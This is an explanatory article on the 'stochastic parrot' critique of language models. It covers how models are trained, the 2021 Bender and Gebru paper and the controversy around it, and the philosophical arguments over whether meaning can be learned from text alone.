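# The stochastic parrot critique: whether language models only recombine text or can learn something new

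## How a language model is trained on text

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for a system that stitches words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. People have since extended the term to several claims, including that language models understand nothing, copy text, only rearrange what others wrote, or cannot produce new knowledge. Opponents answer that a network cannot predict text very well without learning a lot about the world the text describes. Both sides rely on an account of how these models are built that often leaves out an important part.

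### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It is trained to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are more often split into fragments. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from German, where the 12-word title of an Einstein paper becomes 27 tokens.

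Given the words "so long and thanks for", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, these are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and smaller values for the rest. To produce text, a program around the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities (the "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot"), appends it to the input and runs the network again.

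Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, needs only text, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The network assigns its probabilities, the training program compares them with the token that actually came next, and an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, went through more than 15 trillion tokens in this way. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token:

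$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and x_t is the token at position t. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. This amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

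### A model made of word counts

The simplest language model is a table of how often each word followed another, with no neural network. Jurafsky and Martin build one from three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the three begin with "I", so the probability of "I" at the start is 2/3. The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is also 2/3. Counting the end of the sentence as a token, the loss on the first sentence is calculated as follows:

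| Preceding token | Next token | Probability | Minus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| I | am | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| am | Sam | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Sam | (end) | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The average is 0.55. Over all 17 tokens of the corpus it is 0.39, compared with 2.40 for a model that gives each of the eleven possible tokens equal probability, so by the formula's standard the table has learned something.

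The table can also produce a sentence that is not in the corpus, such as "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham". Each of its word pairs appears in the corpus, and the table gives the sentence a probability of 1/18, the same as "Sam I am". This is literally recombination, and if all language models worked this way, there would be little dispute that they only recombine text. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) described such models as "gluing" together very short, overlapping pieces of the training text.

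Any English speaker who has read the three sentences would accept "I do not like ham", but the table gives it a probability of zero, and therefore an infinite loss, because "like ham" never occurs in them. Engineers avoid these zeros with smoothing, which in its crudest form adds one to every count. "Ham" then has a probability of 1/12 after "like", but so do "am" and "not", because the method adds one whether or not a pair makes sense.

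A count table that looks only at the previous word produces incoherent text. One that looks at the previous three words produces much more fluent text, but it has far fewer examples of each context and begins to copy its source. Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 words in Shakespeare's works, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows some 844 million different word pairs, most of which Shakespeare never used. When the table looks at three words, only six continuations are possible after "It cannot be", and one of the samples Jurafsky and Martin print, "It cannot be but so", is a direct quotation from *King John*.

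### What a neural network does differently

A count table cannot generalize from examples of something chasing a cat, a dog or a rabbit to other animals, as a human reader would. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) notes that more smoothing does not fix this, because for an unseen three-word sequence the table can at best fall back on its counts for shorter ones. The corpus contains the relevant examples, but the table has no way to use one to inform its estimate for another.

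Bengio and colleagues proposed a network that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes the probability of the next word from the vectors of the words before it. Training adjusts the vectors along with the network's other parameters. Words that play similar roles end up with similar vectors, and since the computation is smooth, similar vectors lead to similar predictions. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", though the two sentences share only the word "in". The vectors had between 30 and 100 numbers each for a vocabulary of around 17,000 words, too few for the network to treat every word as a separate case.

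Nearly all current language models are transformers, a later and much larger design based on the same principle. Next-token prediction with this type of network has stayed "remarkably consistent across most major models", according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and another step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Since *e* to any power is greater than zero, every continuation of every text gets some probability, even if no one has written it before.

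Giving some probability to word sequences that never appeared in the training text is easy, and even add-one smoothing does it. It matters more how a model distributes that probability, and a transformer's advantage here depends on the data having structure it can learn. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with classic counting methods on artificial languages generated from random probability tables. Counting with smoothing did better when every entry in the table was arbitrary. When the entries came from a smaller set of shared parameters, transformers did better, even against methods designed for such tables. Transformers are thus rather poor at memorising arbitrary counts but good at exploiting regularities that many cases share, and natural language has many such regularities. The experiment does not show how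 deep the regularities are that a transformer learns from real text.

### What the loss leaves open

The loss formula defines what training rewards, but not how the network earns that reward internally. It has no term for meaning, truth or the world, and none for copying or recombination. The stochastic parrot dispute is about which internal methods the network uses, and the formula leaves that open.

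Jurafsky and Martin use "The square root of 4 is" as one example of what a network can learn from predicting text. A network can give "2" a high probability because it has stored that string, or because some part of it computes square roots. The loss is the same in both cases if the probability is the same. The two networks would perform differently on the square root of 1,764 if the training text did not contain it, because only the second could compute the answer.

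Such ambiguity occurs in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes networks that learn a kind of abstract multiplication, using algorithms built from a stock of mathematical components. The components a network uses vary with the random numbers that training starts from. Several algorithms fit the training data equally well, and the one a network learns determines what it does on unfamiliar inputs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 pairs of networks, in which the two members of each pair had different training histories followed by a long shared final phase. Their average accuracies were almost equal, at 98.6% and 98.5%, but they disagreed on 2.7% of individual cases, and their internal patterns stayed measurably different. These were convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, so the figures do not carry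 over to language models, but they do show that networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ internally.

However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings that separately trained networks often develop similar internal patterns, even when they differ in size or design, or when one is trained on images and the other on text. One explanation is that the patterns reflect the structure of the data, which would leave a network less freedom than the formula suggests. How much less has to be measured, and the answer may differ from one skill to the next.

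The popular argument that a language model cannot reason or understand because it is "just" a next-token predictor is incomplete. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this the "Redescription Fallacy": someone describes a system in low-level terms, such as statistics or linear algebra, and concludes from the description alone that it lacks some capacity. Describing a model by its uses doesn't show that it has the capacity, either. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects that to their users the models are joke tellers and sources of advice, which is true, but a model could tell jokes by recombining old ones.

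Critics are right to look for consequences of the training objective itself. During pretraining the network always gets the correct preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats training on correct text and generating from one's own output as separate sources of failure at planning, and shows that a next-token predictor can fail on the kind of problem it was trained on, even with many examples. However, training can also favour a computation that is useless for the next token but helps predict text a paragraph later, because the loss averages over all positions and later positions draw on what the network computed at earlier ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines such features in transformers trained on toy functions, on the board game Othello and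 on language.

### Post-training and the system around the model

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it generated another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a sensible continuation if the user's request is treated as part of a list of exercises.

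Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. In instruction tuning, the model continues to predict tokens, now on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and makes the preferred response more probable. The preferred response can be false. In one of the textbook's examples, adapted from a published set of ratings, the preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie includes the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and other formal reasoning, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

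Training stages vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published stages of several open models, and one version in the OLMo 3 family goes from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no instruction tuning in between.

Reinforcement learning is the training stage that is hardest to fit into the parrot debate. Mueller and Gao (2026), in the university lecture *Post-training*, describe it as learning through experience rather than by copying training data. The model generates its own attempts, and the training signal comes from a checker instead of a human author. Researchers disagree on whether this adds abilities or only brings out ones the model already had from pretraining, but "trained to imitate text" has been an incomplete description of language models for some time. Post-training also alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as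 Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, so it does more than add polite behaviour to an unchanged text predictor.

A product such as a chat assistant adds other parts to the trained weights, including hidden instructions, filters, stored notes about the user, and tools the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or other programs. To use a tool, the model emits a token sequence that stands for an action such as a search. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a model has to name a device, other than the Apple Remote, that can control the program the remote was designed for. It searches for the remote and finds that the program is called Front Row. A search for that name fails, but a more specific one succeeds, and the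 model answers with the keyboard's function keys. The model is still predicting the next token at every step, but the answer came from a page retrieved a moment earlier.

Tools can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In *Contemporary Topics in LLMs*, Canini (2026) describes an AI system from an engineering perspective as "not a model but a distributed system around one".

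Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because "language model" can mean either the trained model or a product built on it. The model's weights stay fixed during use, so they cannot contain this morning's news, but a product with a search engine can look it up. A defender who cites such a product's successes as proof of what a model learns from prediction must first separate out the effects of the search engine, the checker and the post-training. The word "learn" can also mean different things for the model and the product. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its input, but it loses that learning when the conversation ends unless the product has stored it elsewhere.

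### Looking inside

A model's scores on familiar material cannot show how it produces its answers, so much of the evidence in this debate comes from studying what happens inside the models. Three terms recur in this research.

A **representation** is a pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for something in its input. The simplest case is the vector for a single word. Jurafsky and Martin plot a set of these vectors, in which "sweet" lies closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup". Deeper in the network, representations can carry information about whole phrases, such as which noun is the object of which verb.

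A **probe** is a simple predictor trained to extract a given fact from a model's representations. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the representations contain that information. However, a powerful probe may have learned the task itself, and even if it has not, its success does not show that the model uses the information.

In an **intervention**, a researcher changes a representation inside the model to see whether the output changes as predicted. If the researcher replaces the pattern for a singular subject with the one for a plural subject, and the model switches from "is" to "are", the pattern affected the model's choice of verb. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, distinguishes between the representational evidence from probes and the causal evidence from interventions.

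Neither method uniquely determines what a network contains. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that, in simple networks that can be analysed exactly, the internal representations can change continuously while the output stays the same, and that they differ in how easily a linear probe can read them. A probe may therefore find nothing because the information is in a format it can't read. A wrong answer is similarly ambiguous, since the model may represent the fact but fail to use it. *Represented but misread* compares models before and after post-training and finds a change in how they read out what they represent.

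## What the phrase "stochastic parrot" claims

The paper that introduced the phrase is mainly about the costs and harms of ever larger language models. Roughly two of its ten pages discuss what the models understand, and the words "stochastic parrot" appear at the end of a passage about how people read. Much of the later dispute is about claims the paper makes in passing or doesn't make at all.

### How the paper came about

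In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. They wrote the paper in autumn 2020 and presented it at a conference in March 2021. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") then led Google's Ethical AI team. The philosopher Regina Rini had already written of a "statistical parrot" in her contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* by Askell, Chalmers and colleagues, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar comparison.

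The paper became famous partly because of a dispute at Google. In late November 2020 an executive told Gebru to retract it or remove her name and those of several members of her team. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent, and said she would otherwise leave once her team was stable. Google rejected the offer and ended her employment at once. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, citing violations of its code of conduct and security policies. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, had complained that the draft ignored recent work on making models more energy-efficient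 and less biased, issues separate from whether language models understand what they write.

Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about the harms of large language models, not whether they can learn something new. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one transformer, including an automated search for its best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also object that web text overrepresents some groups. GPT-2's training text came from pages linked on Reddit, for example, and 67% of Reddit's US users in 2016 were men. They recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document. They fear that researchers are wasting effort on beating tests of language understanding, and that fluent text will mislead people. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested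 after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

A model that understood every word could still use too much electricity and repeat prejudices found on Reddit, but the complaint about wasted research assumes that the models score well without understanding anything. The paper defends that assumption in the pages around the phrase "stochastic parrot".

### The defining passage

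The passage follows a sample of output from GPT-3, a large model at the time, which had answered questions about the Russian mercenary group Wagner and described its leader's career in detail. The authors argue that the answers seem coherent because readers supply the coherence. People in conversation rely on shared knowledge and on guesses about each other's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same when they read a writer they have never met.

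"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" then says that text from a language model is not grounded in "communicative intent", "any model of the world" or "any model of ...". These are three factual claims, and each needs different evidence.

Intent is the hardest to test, because people disagree about what would count as a machine's intent. One suggested test, given in a footnote, is whether the system or the organisation that deploys it is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is a strange test for something that models supposedly lack, because a court could change the result by holding a company liable for its chatbot's statements, without any change to the model.

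The denial of a world model is much more open to experiment, because researchers can look for such a model with probes and interventions. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who respects the paper, points out in a line-by-line reading of the passage that the denials are about what the text is grounded in, not everything the system contains. On this reading, a map of a city found inside a network refutes the clause only if the network also uses the map when it writes, which interventions can show.

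Salvaggio's criticism would apply even to a model that checks a live timetable to see whether a train has left, because the model receives the timetable as more text. But a passenger who reads a departure board also learns about the train from text, though the passenger has seen trains before. Whether one needs that experience to understand the board is a question about meaning, and a system could track trains accurately whatever the answer.

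Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the paper's claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since companies use human ratings to adjust their models to an imagined reader. This objection has more force now than in 2021, because the models the paper surveys, such as BERT and GPT-3, predate the chat assistants that are adjusted in this way after their initial training.

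The reason given for the denials is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Taken literally, this is false, because people write much of what is on the web to share thoughts with someone. Salvaggio answers that the data preserve the form of such exchanges without the intent behind them. That is a better version of the claim, but it doesn't justify the word "can't". A network that never received intentions directly might still infer something about them from the traces they leave in text. The training loss doesn't rule this out, so whether it happens is an empirical question.

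The middle of the passage describes how people interpret any text through their own command of language and their habit of assuming that someone meant something by it. This is true and useful to know, but it would be true even if language models understood everything, so it can't show that they understand nothing. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says only that if one side of a conversation has no meaning to convey, the meaning that the other side finds is an illusion. Whether language models meet that condition depends on whether the passage's earlier denials are correct.

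"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning". The mention of probability is uncontroversial, although "haphazardly" is an odd word for a system that has learned which continuations are likely. What "stitching together" means depends on how long the sequences are. If they can be single tokens, the description fits any writer who uses only words from the dictionary. If they have to be longer, it becomes a claim about how much output overlaps with the training text, which researchers can measure.

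The whole sentence is literally true of a table of word counts. Bender and colleagues say on the same page that transformers take in far more context and produce text that can seem coherent over several paragraphs, but they still apply "without any reference to meaning" to transformers as well as word-count tables. They support this a page earlier with a theoretical argument that training text contains only form, and with experiments showing that some models did well on tests of understanding by relying on accidental cues in the questions. Researchers exposed this by removing the cues.

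### Whether a description can be wrong

In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She calls model output that looks new a "remix". For the argument itself, she refers readers to *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper in which she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that imitates two people's messages without knowing what they are about.

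She is right that two words don't amount to a hypothesis, so people who want to test one have to write it themselves. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) explicitly set aside the phrase's original meaning and tested a "strong" version, in which surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything a model does. They tested it by giving models instructions for invented languages. Others ignore the distinction. *Stop saying LLM* (2025), for example, treats "stochastic parrots" as a thesis, which it attributes to the papers of 2020 and 2021 together.

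A description can be false even if no one proposed it as a hypothesis. "This bridge has four piers" is false if the bridge has five. Some of what Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 is accurate because it reports how engineers build the models, which learn from text and produce output by sampling from probabilities. That design does not rule out a model of the world playing a part in between. In the same passage, they also make an argument, introduced by "because", and they appeal to experiments when they deny understanding. Bender's disclaimer therefore covers the phrase but not the factual clauses that lead up to it.

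Bender could reply that meaning, by definition, links words to something outside language, so a system that has only seen words has no access to it. No experiment could then refute the phrase "without any reference to meaning", but the phrase would also predict nothing about what models can do. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), however, did predict that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating form. The word "remix" excludes nothing if it covers everything built from familiar tokens, since it then covers every new theorem. If it does exclude something, such as an answer that a network computes with a rule it has learned, then experiments can test whether Bender is right.

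### Which systems the phrase covers

Margaret Mitchell had defended the phrase differently two months earlier. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) applies it only to language models, not to "AI" or whole AI systems. This fits the 2021 paper, which defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. The restriction also rules out some bad arguments on both sides. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) points out that the label "AI" covers chess programs, protein-structure prediction and face matching as well as text generators. Success in protein-structure prediction is no evidence that a language model understands anything, nor is a chatbot's blunder evidence about systems that predict protein structures.

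The restriction leaves some unclear cases, since current models also go through training stages that are not string prediction. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are no longer mere stochastic parrots, but it does not claim that they fully understand the concepts they use. It also warns that the image of a parrot could weaken public demand for regulation, which the 2021 authors probably would not have wanted.

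Mitchell says that the phrase was meant to name the error people make when they associate fluency with intelligence and conclude that language models, being fluent, are intelligent. David Manheim, who has written a taxonomy of the critique, doubts that this was the original purpose and finds the point about readers only in the paragraph after the definition. The text supports Mitchell's account better than Manheim suggests. The defining sentence begins by contrasting what a language model is with how its output makes it seem, and the sentences before it are about readers. Still, models could be intelligent even if their fluency doesn't prove it. The 2021 paper asserts that fluency does not prove understanding, but it also makes the much stronger claim that the models have no understanding.

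Other critics oppose weakening the phrase. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, want people to use it with "mechanistic precision", and they reject the idea that better performance is a reason to revise the critique. They care about what kind of process is at work and who bears its burdens. They have a point about performance, but studies of a model's internals can confirm or refute a precise claim about its mechanism.

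### Seven versions of the critique

Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, separates seven claims that people make with the phrase and gives a verdict on each:

| Version | What it asserts | Manheim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model is only a chain of transition probabilities between tokens | Dead, and never alive |
| Optimization-artifact | Its competence is brittle pattern-matching that fails in unfamiliar conditions | Ill or dead |
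| Unreasoning | Its internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | It cannot really update its beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Ill |
| Social-normative | It cannot answer for what it asserts | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | It lacks a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable |

Manheim mainly complains that critics who use the same slogan may agree on little else, and that someone who loses the argument over one version of the claim can switch to another without saying so. This is fair, but defenders of language models do something similar when they refute the crudest version and treat the question as settled.

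His own treatment of the Markovian version is too quick. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens at a time fits this definition exactly, with those tokens as the state. But it can't be a table of counted transitions, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10<sup>5000</sup> possible states, and no training text could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The network has to compute probabilities for contexts it has never seen, and calling the result a Markov chain doesn't explain how. It is also not clear that Bender and colleagues held the Markovian view. One reader objected in the comments that they describe the move from count-based models to transformers as a series of big steps.

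The same reader noticed a more serious gap. The list omits grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about. Grounding is central to the 2020 argument to which Bender now refers people. The list does include accountability, which Salvaggio makes part of his own definition of a stochastic parrot. Manheim thinks no engineering progress can refute this definition, because whether to hold a system to account is partly a decision for society. For the same reason, the definition has little bearing on what a model can learn from text.

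### Five claims

The question whether language models only recombine text or can learn something new involves five claims:

- The **meaning claim**: a system trained on form alone, that is, on the marks or sounds of language without what people use them to convey, cannot learn what words mean. This is the argument of 2020, condensed in 2021 into "without any reference to meaning".
- The **copying claim**: model output is largely repeated from the training text. The ordinary word "parrot" suggests this, but Bender and colleagues treat memorised text as a separate risk, mainly to privacy.
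- The **recombination claim**: output that is not copied only rearranges surface patterns of the training text. "Stitching together" and "remix" both express it.
- The **no-world-model claim**: nothing inside the model stands for the state of the world that a text describes. It is close to the denial of 2021, though on Salvaggio's reading that denial is narrower.
- The **no-new-knowledge claim**: a language model cannot arrive at a truth that people did not already have. The 2021 paper does not contain this claim, which came with later uses of the phrase.

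Suppose a model learns only from passengers' notes about one city's buses, such as "line 3 goes from Abbey to Mill" and "from Mill, line 7 goes to Harbour". If it mostly repeats these notes word for word, the copying claim is true of it. The meaning claim could still be false, because a clerk who reads a timetable aloud is also copying but knows what a bus is.

Now suppose that the model joins notes wherever they name the same stop, and prints a route from Abbey to Harbour that appears in none of them. The copying claim fails for that output, but the recombination claim holds. If the route is real and no passenger or planner had noticed it, the no-new-knowledge claim is doubtful too, even though the model only spliced text. One could object that the model found the route by chance, since it would also have joined two notes about lines that never ran in the same year. Someone would have to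 check the timetable before anyone knew that the route existed.

A more capable model might develop an internal map of which stops are connected and use it to find a way around when a user mentions that Mill is closed. The no-world-model claim and the recombination claim would then both be false of that model. It would still have produced no new knowledge if the city's planners already knew every route it found. The meaning claim might also still be true, because the same map would fit a network of water pipes equally well, and a critic can say that nothing in the model connects the word "bus" with buses. An opponent would answer that thousands of notes about buses also mention drivers, fares and rain, and that no network of pipes would fit all of those details.

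A probe might also find the map inside the model, even though editing the map by hand doesn't change the routes the model prints. The claim that the model has no world model would then be false, but the claim that it only recombines text could still be true, because the model could contain a map of the city and still write its directions by splicing old notes.

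## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what words mean. The best-known language models at the time were BERT and GPT-2, but the argument is meant to apply to any system that learns only by predicting strings, regardless of its size or the amount of training text.

### The argument

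Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes people use the expressions for. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each match an expression in E with an intent in I. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. A person who says "Open the window!" wants a real window opened. Intents can also concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds, but they always concern something other than language.

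Expressions also have a standing meaning, the part that stays constant from one use to the next. Someone who hears that a photographer asked a customer "to do a Napoleon" starts from what "Napoleon" ordinarily means and works out that the photographer wanted a hand tucked inside a coat. According to Bender and Koller's argument, a learner who sees only text can learn neither the intents nor the standing meanings. It has three premises:

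- Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
- A language model's training data contain only expressions.
- A learner cannot recover a relation from one side of it.

A list of married men, for example, does not tell anyone whom they married.

The argument has two well-known forerunners. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in books, and concluded that nothing in such a system understands Chinese. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unknown words. Searle granted that his system could converse perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This makes their position easier to check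 than his.

### The octopus and the Java programs

In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

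The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar prompt, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

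The catapult example illustrates how a reader like A can find a reply meaningful by assuming that someone meant it. The bear example illustrates a prediction that statistics about words will fail once a reply has to fit real objects. This prediction has held up poorly. By the time Coelho Mollo and Millière published *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Bender and Koller had expected failure because people always find new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a neural network can also respond to new messages by using what they share with old ones. The octopus also had much less to learn from, since it read only two people's messages, while a language model is trained on trillions of words, many of them about rope, bears and coconuts.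 Bender and Koller answer that the amount of form is irrelevant to their principle, which may be true, but it made a large difference to the test they proposed.

The Java example avoids the complications of human conversation, because a program's meaning is the output it gives for each input. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that this seems "patently unfair", but say the unfairness is their point, because the training data lack the information the task requires.

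Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what another piece of code should return. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could pick up some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, in which case they said it would have partial grounding as well as form. This is a large concession, because unit tests are themselves text, so a corpus of nothing but text can contain evidence of what the text means. Experiments are needed to establish whether a learner must be told which lines are tests or can find out by predicting them.

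### Meaning as a place in a web of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the argument's definition of meaning. People understand many words that don't refer to any object, such as "justice", or "perpetual motion machine", which describes something that cannot exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps people have seen. If a country made its stamps of clear glass, or sold them entirely online, people would still recognise them as stamps because they are bought to have a letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

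If this is right, text could teach a lot of meaning, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They think reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, has some value, but they treat it as one optional part of a concept. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it may know other things about coconuts, much as people knew a lot about water before anyone knew it was H<sub>2</sub>O.

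Bender and Koller expected disagreement over the word "meaning", and answered that defining it by relations among expressions leaves out the main function of language, conveying intents. Piantadosi and Hill think that language models have intents of a kind, because their sentences come from internal states that play conceptual roles and because the models probably plan ahead implicitly. This was more a conjecture than a finding when they wrote it in 2022.

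A more serious difficulty is that a web of relations may fit many different worlds. For example, the map of bus stops could equally describe water pipes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are indefinitely many coherent webs, and that something outside the web has to select the one that fits our world. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose logical role may be their whole meaning.

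It may not take much to select the right one, though. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, the researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical computer codes, and it then produced good codes for other colour words. The web has many lists of such codes, so this alone is weak evidence. But the researchers also tested directions such as "left" and "north" on small grids made of text characters, and GPT-3 still coped when they rotated the whole grid. A model that had learned nothing about how directions relate to each other could not have done this from a few examples. If a few examples are enough to connect a set of related words to a domain such as colour or direction, then the model had already learned most of what it needed from text.

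### Words that come with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the claim that training data are only form. They ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a logic student who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke has done so even though he has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake, and everything of substance he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel.

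Luke's word still refers to Peano because he took it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, known as the externalist theory of reference. In one of Putnam's examples, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because of the word's history and because they rely on experts who know the difference.

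The sentences in a language model's training data have the same sort of history. If the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano, and it needs no experience of him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it belongs. Belonging may require an intention to use words as the community does, at least implicitly, as a small child intends to, and they leave open whether a model can have such an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ignorance does not show that reference works without intentions.

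History alone also seems too weak a requirement for reference. The table of word counts built from three sentences got its "ham" from a community that talks about ham. If its "ham" refers to ham, then we can't judge how much a system has learned by whether its words refer. If it doesn't, belonging to that community must require more than getting words from it. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can *learn* how words relate to the world, while they themselves ask only whether its words *have* such a relation. Their argument counts against the idea that a model's output is as meaningless as tracks in the sand, but the model might still not have learned what its words refer to.

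### Internal states that can be wrong about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in the model's internal states as well as its words. They find that researchers use "grounding" for five kinds of link: from words to objects, to sensations and movements, to other words, to the shared assumptions of a conversation, and to entries in a database. They argue that only links to objects solve the problem, because the other four connect one representation to another, as Harnad's dictionary does.

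They take their conditions for such a link from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. The second condition matters because, on this account, a state can represent something only if it can misrepresent it. A nerve cell that evolution selected for detecting edges misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it wasn't selected to carry that information.

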